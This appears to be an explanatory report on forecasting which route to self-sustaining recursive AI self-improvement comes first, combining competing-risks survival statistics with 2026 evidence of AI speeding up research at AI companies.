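# Which route to self-improving AI arrives first: forecasting with competing risks

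## The candidate routes and what would count as arrival

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI carries out the next round. The idea was a thought experiment for most of its history, but it is now a practical forecasting question because the companies that build AI systems use those systems to do much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that entered its codebase.

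Forecasters usually ask when AI self-improvement will take off, but an answer such as "around 2030" fits very different events because there are several possible routes. Automating the software research at AI companies might be enough, or AI might also have to design and build its own chips. Or the first system to drive its own improvement might be of a kind that no large company trains today.

The route affects who controls the process. If software research alone is enough, control goes to whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most AI computing power and most leading developers are in the United States, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that a single company could pull far ahead. If the process also needs better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain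 influence over its pace. If it needs many more chips, and therefore more mines, power stations and factories, Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to matter more, since they can expand industry quickly.

The routes also differ in how much warning they give. A leading model takes about three months to train, while a chip factory takes years to build, in plain view. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Even insiders may recognise that a model has crossed a threshold too late for the threshold to give much warning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to private company data when it examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered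 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Sixty years of definitions

The idea goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess about its successors, since machines would design them. His argument starts once the first machine exists, and it contains nothing about chips, factories or how long a round of improvement takes.

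Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent by themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He gave one window for all four, saying he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might produce superhuman intelligence first, but he did not divide his probability among the routes. He noted that the first three depend largely on progress in computer hardware. Hardware is therefore a shared driver, a factor that raises or lowers the chances of several routes together.

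Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described five routes in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*: AI that borrows principles from the brain, AI that programmers work out from mathematical first principles, brute computing force, a digital copy of a scanned brain (whole brain emulation) and the biological enhancement of people. He wrote that nobody knew which would arrive first. He also expected the routes to overlap, with work on emulation probably producing brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation.

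Vinge and Bostrom listed paths to superhuman intelligence, which differs from self-improvement because a smarter mind doesn't start a self-improvement loop until it works on building the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" (2007) does describe self-improvement, since it means a program that people design to understand and modify itself. There were many such terms by 2026. Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes 28 publications from Good onwards, and most of the terms in it were never adopted by a second person. Some of the definitions describe what a machine can do and others describe how fast something grows, so the two kinds may not be met at the same time. The economist William Nordhaus, for instance, put the singularity at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year.

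Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a definition of each sort in *Import AI 460* (2026). His "maximalist" version is an AI system that can autonomously design its own successor, and he gives this a 60% chance by the end of 2028. His "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, which he believes has begun at Anthropic. Clark calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The main evidence is an eightfold rise in the amount of code merged, which Anthropic concedes almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

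Neither version makes a good event to forecast. The prosaic one arrives gradually, so it has no clear start date. The maximalist one could have a date, but an AI might design a successor that is only slightly better and takes more work to produce than the previous model did. A forecast about runaway progress needs an event defined by the rate of progress.

### Three feedback loops

The usual measure of that rate is effective compute (E), which is software efficiency (A) multiplied by physical computing power (C), or E = A × C. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, explains software efficiency in terms of training, where better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. If a company doubles its chips and finds algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops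 through which AI could raise effective compute, one through software, which raises A, and two through chips, which raise C.

In the software loop, AI systems do the research and engineering at an AI company. They find better training algorithms, generate better training data and improve what happens after training, such as fine-tuning and how a model uses computing power while it answers. The company trains a new model with these improvements, and that model takes over the research. Training takes about three months and makes up most of the generation time, which is the time needed to go round the loop once. Changes made after training are quicker. Forethought estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that software efficiency could rise by about twelve orders of magnitude (a trillionfold) before reaching physical limits.

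In the chip technology loop, AI improves the chips themselves by taking over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories then produce chips that each do more computation, AI companies use those chips to train and run stronger models, and the models do further chip research. Fitting new technology into the factories and printing a useful stock of chips takes many months, though the lag varies a good deal with the kind of advance. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas an advance at ASML has to be built into a new machine and installed in a factory before it yields any chips. Forethought estimates the room for improvement at about six orders of magnitude.

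In the chip production loop, robots mine materials and build and run chip factories, the extra chips train better AI, and that AI designs better robots. This is the slowest loop, because new factories take years to build and the loop needs advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly. Its returns are more plausible, though, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories as long as there are enough resources. Forethought estimates that the energy available on Earth would allow about five orders of magnitude of growth. Which loop AI takes over first is debatable, and a later loop may well start while an earlier one is still running.

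### When a speed-up counts as an arrival

Arrival is the date when self-sustaining acceleration first begins. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising even though inputs from outside the loop, such as people and money, stay fixed. The condition on outside inputs matters because AI companies are expanding quickly, and a company that hires more researchers and buys more chips every quarter can speed up without a feedback loop.

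Full automation of research is a different milestone. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whom Cunningham quotes, describe systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. A company could have such systems and its progress could still slow down.

Suppose human researchers double a company's software efficiency every ten months. Automated researchers then replace all of them, and the next doubling takes one month. The company's chips stay the same, so it can run twice as many automated researchers only when its software becomes twice as efficient. How long later doublings take depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency needs four times as much research as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so the doubling takes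 twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

| Returns to research (r) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2 | 1 month | 0.71 months | 0.5 months | 0.35 months | 0.25 months |

If r is 0.5, the company gets four doublings in fifteen months, much faster than its old pace, but the fifth takes sixteen months, longer than people used to need. This doesn't count as arrival, even though no person does any research at any point. If r is 1, growth is fast but steady. The loop accelerates by itself only if r is above 1.

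Progress might also accelerate for a while when people are still involved. Anthropic expects a period in which AI does most of the work while people still choose the directions and judge the results. During that period, the work that hasn't sped up limits the overall pace, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people still do a twentieth of the work at the old speed, the work overall can go at most twenty times as fast, and the acceleration ends there unless the human share keeps shrinking.

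Physical limits would eventually end any acceleration, so "keeps rising" needs an agreed definition. A workable one is three successive doublings of effective compute, each taking less time than the one before, not counting the one-time jump as machines replace people. Observers could therefore date an arrival only some time after it happened.

The best current evidence of a speed-up falls short of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with company data and staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the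 benchmark analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other companies.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But companies also use compute to run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of this compute as AI made its researchers faster. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises the pace by about 46%, while doubling both doubles it. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. Compute that a company buys from a chip industry run by people is an outside input, so the progress it brings does not count towards an arrival.

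In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the METR report that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. That threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI rather than compute as the plausible cause. A company could meet it by doubling its pace once and then holding steady for ten years, which would not count as arrival. Cotra's more alarming inference, superintelligence within a year, requires the acceleration to compound, which nobody has yet shown. Wen (2026) surveys the technical work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds systems that, in limited settings, improve how they produce later improvements, but no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

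### The routes and the rule for telling them apart

A forecaster who divides probability among routes needs a list in which every arrival falls under exactly one route. No one seems to have published a forecast of this kind for recursive self-improvement, so the list below is new. It draws on Forethought's loops and the older catalogues of paths.

In Route A, the software loop of automated research on successive models is strong enough to accelerate AI progress on existing hardware, without more or better chips.

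Route B is acceleration that begins only once AI-improved chips, or AI-run production of chips, join the loop. It covers two of Forethought's scenarios, one in which better chip technology is enough and one in which robots also have to build the factories. A forecaster especially interested in industrial policy might want to treat the two scenarios as separate routes.

Route C is acceleration in a different kind of system. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, and the answer depends on the route. In route A, it is a company's whole line of models, where each model trains a replacement instead of improving itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the "easy" version and uses "hard" for a system that changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals.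 A program that rewrites itself this way would belong to route C, as would a new learning method that replaces current training methods, a collective of agents that improves by reorganising itself without a new model, or a brain emulation that works on faster emulations.

Two outcomes remain in which no route arrives. The first is a lasting deliberate halt, in which governments or companies stop the relevant work and do not resume it. This is demanding, since by Anthropic's account a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and each to verify that the others had stopped. A unilateral pause does not count, because it would mostly change which company was in front, and a temporary pause does not count, because it would only delay an arrival. The second outcome is no arrival by the horizon, the date on which the forecast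 ends. It covers every other case without an arrival, including a stall in AI progress, a war that cuts off the supply of chips, and a loop that takes longer than people expected.

To attribute an arrival, one asks two questions in a fixed order. Would the acceleration have begun at about that date if companies had had only successive models of the kind they were already training? If not, it belongs to route C. If so, would it have begun on the chips that people would have designed and built by then without help from AI? A yes puts it under route A, a no under route B. Both questions concern the start of the acceleration. If automated researchers set it off on existing chips and invent a wholly new learning method a month later, the arrival stays with route A. And the help that AI gives to chip designers does not turn every arrival into route B, because it counts only if the acceleration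 would not have begun without it. (Applying the rule to a real company is harder than stating it; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.)

Some cases are hard to classify as A or B. Suppose that automated researchers have worked for a year on fixed chips, and each doubling has taken longer than the last. They then devise a training algorithm that runs well only on a chip with an unusual memory layout. AI designs the chip, a factory delivers it eight months later, and the doublings start to get shorter. Although the decisive idea was software, the acceleration would not have begun without the AI-designed chip, so this is route B. If human engineers had been bringing out the same chip anyway, it would have been route A. The label depends on who designed the chip because a forecaster would have had to follow AI's progress in chip design to anticipate the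 first arrival, but that would not have helped with the second. Such cases should be uncommon if Forethought is right that algorithms tied to new hardware drive less of the progress than ordinary training and post-training work.

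## How competing-risks arithmetic works

A patient can be at risk from heart disease and cancer at the same time, but someone who dies of cancer can't later die of heart disease. In a study of deaths from heart disease, statisticians therefore call cancer a competing risk. The term also covers non-fatal events when a study records only which event comes first. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) gives the example of a study that records which comes first for each person: a diagnosis of heart disease, a diagnosis of cancer, or death. The routes to recursive self-improvement are competing risks in this wider sense. The arithmetic uses only the first arrival, so it works whether or not a second route could still follow.

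### From smallpox tables to hazards

In 1662, John Graunt used weekly records from London parishes to compare the risks of dying from different diseases. The review *Mathematical epidemiology* credits him with the first approach to a theory of competing risks. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli took the problem much further in a memoir he read to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in April 1760. He wanted to know whether governments should inoculate everyone against smallpox at birth. Inoculation gave lifelong protection but killed a small share of recipients.

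Bernoulli knew how many people died at each age, but he had no records of the ages at which people died of smallpox. He therefore assumed that a person who had never had smallpox had a one-in-eight chance of catching it each year, and that one in eight of those who caught it died (Gosztonyi, 2021, *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*). The resulting mortality table, available as *Table I of Daniel Bernoulli*, follows 1,300 newborns. By the age of 16, about 91 (7%) have died of smallpox, 587 (45%) have died of something else, and 622 (48%) are alive. The shares add up to 100% because every child is in exactly one group.

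Bernoulli also calculated that life expectancy at birth would be about three years longer without smallpox. The actuarial history *Smallpox and the double decrement table* (2012) credits him with the first life table with two causes of death, and with a related table with only one. Forecasts about AI need the same distinction. A route's cumulative incidence is the probability that it arrives by a given date and is the first to do so, which corresponds to the smallpox deaths in the two-cause table. A route's standalone probability is the probability that it would arrive by that date if no other route existed, which corresponds to a table with every other cause removed.

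Statisticians later modeled each patient as having a hidden date of death for every cause and dying on the earliest one. Nobody can observe the later dates, and estimating them requires assumptions that nobody can test. For this reason, according to Lindqvist's *Competing Risks* (2006), Prentice and colleagues rejected the hidden dates in 1978 and started instead from cause-specific hazards, which are rates that can be estimated from the data.

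### The formulas

The cause-specific hazard h_k(t) is the rate at which route k arrives at time t, given that no route has arrived yet. If T is the time of the first arrival, then

h_k(t) = lim (Δt → 0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δt and the route is k, given T ≥ t) / Δt

The hazard for route k is the chance that it arrives in a short interval, given that no route has arrived before then, divided by the length of the interval. A hazard of 0.10 a year means a chance of about 0.027% on any one day. A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At a constant hazard of 2 a year, the average wait is six months.

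The total hazard is the sum of the hazards of all the routes:

h(t) = Σ h_k(t)

They add up in this simple way because only one route can be first. From the total hazard comes survival, S(t). Statisticians took the word from medicine, but here it means the probability that no route has arrived by time t:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The exponential comes from repeated multiplication. Suppose the total hazard is 0.15 a year. If there were one chance of an arrival each year, the probability of getting through the year without one would be 1 − 0.15, or 85%. With twelve monthly chances of 0.0125 each, it would be 0.9875 to the twelfth power, or 86.0%. As the intervals shrink, the result approaches exp(−0.15), which is 86.1%. When the hazard changes over time, the exponent uses the integral, which adds up the hazard between the start and time t.

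Cumulative incidence combines a route's own hazard with survival:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(u) · S(u) du

Route k can arrive first at moment u only if no route has arrived before then, which has probability S(u). Given that, route k arrives at the rate h_k(u). The integral adds up the product S(u)h_k(u) over every moment until t. At any date, the cumulative incidences of all the routes and the probability of no arrival add up to 100%.

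Survival depends on every route's hazard, so information about chips alone isn't enough to calculate the chance that chips come first. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer treatment that makes fatal heart disease more likely and has no effect on the cancer. Fewer patients die of cancer because more die of heart disease first.

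Forecasters tend to think in whole years, for which there is a discrete-time version in *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025), by Piller, Orsini and colleagues. In this version the hazard h_k(j) is an ordinary probability, the chance that route k arrives first in year j, given that nothing arrived in any earlier year. The total hazard h(j) is again the sum over routes, and the integrals become a product and a sum:

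S(j) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(j))

F_k(j) = h_k(1)·S(0) + h_k(2)·S(1) + … + h_k(j)·S(j − 1), where S(0) = 1

This example uses 10,000 possible futures and yearly probabilities of 10% for route A, 3% for B and 2% for C. In the first year, A arrives in 1,000 futures, B in 300 and C in 200, which leaves 8,500 with no arrival. In the second year, the same percentages apply only to those 8,500, so A arrives in 850, B in 255 and C in 170, which leaves 7,225. After two years, A has come first in 1,850 futures, or 18.5%.

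### An example with three routes

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazards stay constant at 0.10 a year for route A (software), 0.03 for route B (chips) and 0.02 for route C (a different kind of system). The total hazard is 0.15 a year. The probability that no route arrives within ten years is exp(−1.5), or 22%, so the probability that at least one does is 78%.

With constant hazards, the formula for cumulative incidence reduces to

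F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × (1 − exp(−h·t))

which Lindqvist also gives. Each route receives a share of the 78% in proportion to its hazard. Route A has two-thirds of the total hazard, so its cumulative incidence is 52%.

| | Hazard per year | Standalone probability by year 10 | Probability of coming first by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.10 | 63% | 52% |
| Route B | 0.03 | 26% | 16% |
| Route C | 0.02 | 18% | 10% |
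| No arrival | | | 22% |
| Total | 0.15 | 107% | 100% |

(The yearly version, with probabilities of 10%, 3% and 2%, leaves a 20% chance of no arrival instead of 22%. The small gap arises because a continuous hazard of 0.15 amounts to a yearly probability of only 13.9%.)

Each route's standalone probability is 1 − exp(−∫h_k), where h_k is that route's hazard. For route A that is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. This assumes that A's hazard would be the same if the other routes did not exist. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes this independence assumption as untestable in the medical setting.

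Even if the assumption holds, adding the standalone probabilities is a mistake. They total 107% because they count some futures more than once. If software would have arrived in year 4 and chips in year 7, that future counts towards both the 63% and the 26%, although only software comes first. Multiplying the chances that each route fails to arrive, 0.37 × 0.74 × 0.82, gives the correct probability that none arrives, the 22% in the table. The mistake is easy to miss when the total is below 100%. Over two years, the three standalone probabilities add up to 28%, while the true probability of an arrival is 26%.

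If forecasters learn something encouraging about automated software research and double A's hazard to 0.20, A's cumulative incidence by year 10 rises from 52% to 73%, and the chance of no arrival falls from 22% to 8%. Route B's cumulative incidence falls from 16% to 11%, although its hazard is still 0.03 and no one has learned anything about chips. Someone who followed only B's probability could easily mistake the drop for bad news from the chip industry.

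Doubling all three hazards, as a surge of investment might, raises B only a little, from 16% to 19%. Arrivals of every kind come sooner, but B's share of them is still a fifth. As long as the hazards keep the same proportions, the probability that an arrival came by a given route doesn't depend on its date, so an arrival in year 9 is exactly as likely to come from chips as one in year 1.

### Censoring

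Medical researchers can overstate the risk of a fatal heart attack in the same way if they treat patients who died of cancer like patients they have lost track of. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, and others move away and lose touch. Researchers know only that these patients die after their last contact, and statisticians call such dates of death censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual method for estimating survival from incomplete records, assumes that censored patients have the same future risk as those still under observation. That is often reasonable for someone who has moved house, but it makes no sense for someone who has died of cancer, whose risk of a fatal heart attack is now zero.

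Austin and colleagues measured the size of the error among 16,237 people hospitalized with heart failure in Ontario. Within five years, 5,970 had died of cardiovascular causes and 4,245 of other causes. The cumulative incidence of cardiovascular death was therefore 36.8%. The Kaplan–Meier method, with the other deaths counted as censored, gave 43.0%. This higher figure estimates the risk in an imaginary population in which people can die only of cardiovascular disease, so it corresponds to a standalone probability. The difference can change medical decisions. In a study of older women that Austin and colleagues cite, a standard model classed 18% as being at high risk of coronary heart disease, while a model that allowed for competing deaths classed only 8% as high risk.

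Counting deaths from other causes as censored is the right way to estimate a cause-specific hazard, because the hazard concerns only patients who are alive and at risk. But converting that hazard into a probability without including the other hazards gives the wrong result.

In a forecast about AI, the horizon censors the outcome. If a ten-year forecast ends without an arrival, the forecaster knows only that any arrival must come later. The "no arrival" row in the table therefore covers both a later arrival and none at all. A temporary pause in AI research would lower the hazards while it lasted, but it wouldn't censor the outcome, because people would go on watching for an arrival. A lasting deliberate halt competes with the routes and needs its own hazard. If that hazard were 0.02 a year in the example, the ten-year probabilities would be 48% for A, 14% for B, 10% for C and 10% for a halt,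 leaving 18% for neither an arrival nor a halt.

### Late starts and median dates

Bernoulli's rival Jean d'Alembert objected that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it must vary with age, and that nobody had the data to say how. Assuming constant hazards for AI raises a similar problem, because some routes cannot begin until other things are in place. If a route depends on robots that can build factories, for example, its hazard might be close to zero for years and then rise quickly.

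Suppose route B has no hazard until year 5 and a hazard of 0.10 a year after that, while A and C together keep their constant 0.12. On its own, B would have a 39% chance of arriving by year 10, since 1 − exp(−0.5) is 0.39. But B can come first only if neither A nor C arrives in the first five years, and the probability of that is exp(−0.6), or 55%. If neither has arrived by then, the total hazard from year 5 is 0.22, so the probability of some arrival in the next five years is 1 − exp(−1.1), or 67%. The probability that B arrives first in that period is 0.10/0.22 of that 67%, or 30%. The probability that B comes first by year 10 is therefore 55% of 30%, or 17%.

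B's chance of coming first (17%) is lower than its standalone probability (39%) partly because B has rivals and partly because it starts late. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the decade, at 0.05 a year, B's chance of coming first would rise to 24%. If B instead had a hazard of 0.10 a year for the first five years and none afterwards, the chance would be 30%. The standalone probability is 39% in all three cases, so a forecast that gives only that figure cannot distinguish between them.

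The late start also makes the arrival date evidence about the route now. An arrival before year 5 cannot be B, and one after year 5 has a 45% chance of being B. If five years pass with no arrival, B's chance of coming first by year 10 rises from 17% to 30%, even with no news about chips.

Many forecasts give only a median date, by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. In the constant-hazard example, the standalone medians are about 7 years for A, 23 for B and 35 for C. A has the earliest median and is the most likely to arrive first, but there is a one-in-three chance that B or C arrives before it. The median for the first arrival by any route is 4.6 years, earlier than all three standalone medians, because each route adds to the chance that something arrives soon.

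The route with the shorter median time can even be the less likely one to arrive first. Suppose the software route has a 45% chance of taking 2 years, because existing methods are enough, and otherwise takes 10. The chip route has a 55% chance of taking 6 years and otherwise takes 30. The median is 10 years for software and 6 for chips, which suggests that chips will arrive first. But if the two are independent, software arrives first whenever it takes 2 years (45%) and also when it takes 10 and chips take 30 (another 25%), for a total of about 70%.

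"Route B arrives first" may have no median date. With constant hazards, B has a fifth of the total hazard, so its cumulative incidence never exceeds 20% and cannot reach the 50% that defines a median.

### The Fine–Gray hazard

Anyone who takes these methods from the medical literature will meet another quantity, the subdistribution hazard. It comes from Fine and Gray (1999), in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk*. Clinicians wanted to know how a treatment or a patient's characteristics changed the probability of dying from a particular cause, and effects on cause-specific hazards don't translate directly into that. Fine and Gray therefore modelled the cumulative incidence itself, with a hazard defined as

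λ_k(t) = −d/dt log(1 − F_k(t))

The subdistribution hazard is the rate at which route k arrives first among all futures in which it has not yet done so, including those in which another route has already won and k can no longer come first. In a medical study, this would mean counting a patient who has died of cancer as still at risk of dying from heart disease. Fine and Gray called this "unnatural", but it makes the hazard match the cumulative incidence.

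Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, explain how the two hazards fit together:

λ_k(t) = h_k(t) × S(t) / (1 − F_k(t))

The reduction factor is the chance that no route has arrived divided by the chance that B has not come first. It starts at 1 and shrinks as rivals arrive. By year 10 of the constant-hazard example, those chances are 22% and 84%, so the factor is 0.26. B's cause-specific hazard is still 0.030 a year, but its subdistribution hazard has dropped from 0.030 to 0.008. If A's hazard had been twice as high, B's subdistribution hazard would have dropped to 0.003.

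Among the heart-failure patients still alive, those with cancer died of cardiac causes at almost the same rate as those without. The ratio of the cause-specific hazards, with cancer against without, was 0.96, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The ratio of the subdistribution hazards was 0.82, which could be misread as evidence that cancer protected the heart. This ratio was lower because cancer raised the rate of death from other causes by 85%, so fewer patients with cancer lived long enough to die of heart disease.

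The sociologist Paul Allison demonstrated the problem in a post for Statistical Horizons by simulating 10,000 cases with two competing events, A and B, and a variable that affected only B. A model of cause-specific hazards correctly gave a coefficient near zero for the variable's effect on A, about −0.01. The Fine–Gray model gave about −0.21, which a researcher could easily have read as evidence that the variable directly reduced the hazard of A.

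Austin and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Fine–Gray model for predicting a patient's prospects, and cause-specific hazards for studying what causes a disease. Their advice on prediction does not necessarily extend to AI forecasts based on judgements, because Fine–Gray's advantage lies in fitting a model to thousands of recorded outcomes, with a direct link between each characteristic and the final probability. A forecaster who starts from judgements can get the same cumulative incidences from a full set of cause-specific hazards, and can also see which judgement caused each change in them.

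### What to ask a forecaster

A forecaster can therefore usefully ask an expert a conditional question. For example, if no route has arrived by the start of 2030, what is the chance that AI-improved chips set off self-sustaining acceleration during that year, before anything else does? A chip specialist can answer by considering the state of factories and chip design in 2030. To estimate how likely chips are to come first by 2035, the specialist would also need a view on the progress of software research and on systems that may not exist yet. Different experts can estimate the hazards for different routes, as long as they agree on the background conditions, and the forecaster can then combine the estimates using the formulas.

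If the yearly hazards for all routes add up to no more than 100% within each year, the cumulative incidences calculated from them never total more than 100%. When experts estimate each cumulative incidence separately, the total can exceed 100%.

Cause-specific hazards are also easier to update. When a year passes without an arrival, the forecaster drops that year and applies the same formulas to the remaining ones. Putter and colleagues point out that the subdistribution hazard is not useful for this kind of updating, because it still accounts for rivals that might have arrived in the past but are now known not to have.

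Each hazard is conditional on no route having arrived yet, and a year without an arrival can be evidence about how hard a route is. Suppose a forecaster thinks A's hazard is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.02 a year, and that the other hazards are the same in both cases. The average today is 0.11. The probability that A doesn't arrive within five years is 37% if its hazard is 0.20 and 90% if it is 0.02, so after five years with no arrival, the forecaster should give the higher hazard a probability of 29%. The average is then 0.07. The forecaster should therefore use 0.07 today as A's hazard for year 5, even without expecting A to become harder. Using 0.11 for every year would overstate A's later chances.

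These numbers are judgements. The Ontario researchers could count 10,215 deaths and sort them by cause, but nobody has shown that any route to self-sustaining acceleration has ever arrived. Statisticians fit hazards by choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. A patient who dies of cause k at time t contributes h_k(t) × S(t) to that probability, and a patient who is still alive contributes S(t). The history of AI is like the record of one patient who is still alive, and a single S(t) is largest when every hazard is zero. An estimate from this record alone would therefore be that recursive self-improvement never arrives, but one such case is too little evidence to support that conclusion.

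We can learn even less from the record about the route. Survival depends only on the total hazard, so the absence of an arrival fits a hazard of 0.10 for software and 0.03 for chips exactly as well as the reverse. Lindqvist argues that in practice it often makes sense to use prior beliefs to model mechanisms that the data cannot reveal. We have to do this for AI, because only evidence about how each route works can justify giving software a higher hazard than chips.

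## The case that automated software research arrives first

Giving route A the highest hazard requires two claims: that AI will take over software research before it takes over chip design or chip manufacture, and that software research alone will then be enough to accelerate progress. The evidence for the first claim is good, and it grew through 2026. The second claim is about 50% likely, even by Forethought's estimate.

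Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has called recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense "a present phenomenon", according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark as writing that the stronger version, in which AI builds its successors alone, could come "in the near future".

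### Once round the loop

Suppose researchers suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long tasks. Someone has to write the code that prepares the data, train small models on the old and new mixes, find out why some runs crashed, compare the results and judge whether the gain will hold at full scale. If that seems likely, the company uses the new mix in its next big training run. About three months later, the company has a better model, which does more of these jobs in the next round.

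AI has progressed furthest in coding. Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions by difficulty, and Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended ones in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judges success, so the increase is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

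AI is also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster, but the comparison between models is like for like.

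OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had done so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that agents in OpenAI's research organisation now log 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June they worked fewer hours than people did. The median researcher with coding agents uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users use more than $7,000. These figures measure how much work researchers hand over to agents, but not how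 much of that work is useful.

OpenAI also scores its models on this kind of work with its RSI Index, which covers tasks such as debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, tuning training recipes and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 57.9%, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. As the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) points out in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score is therefore not a pass rate, nor does it mean that the loop is 57.9% complete. A higher score shows that a model is more useful in AI research, but progress would accelerate only if each new model also made the next improvement come sooner.

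Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Outside scrutiny is uncommon, and Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, called an October report on the companies' efforts "a rare look". Company figures can be too high or too low. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, but Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had good reasons to distrust an earlier staff survey in the company's February risk report, including its small sample, its framing and past research showing that people answer such questions badly.

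In August, however, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

### Why software would come before chips

Forethought argues that software research will be automated first, partly because it happens entirely on computers, where an agent can write a program, run it and measure the result. Chip research is also largely thinking and design, but its experiments are physical, so automatic feedback is harder to get. Building and running chip factories also requires robots.

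AI companies can also generate all the data they need to train a model to do AI research, and they can change their own workflow to suit the model. They have less access to chip engineering, where much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. Forethought expects the greater variety of chip engineers' tasks to delay automation further.

Companies would have a reason to start with software even if other work were equally easy to automate, because each round of software improvement is shorter. At three months a round, a company could train twelve successive models in the three years that a new factory might take to build. If AI took over software research and chip research at the same time, software research would still complete several rounds before the first AI-designed chips arrived in quantity.

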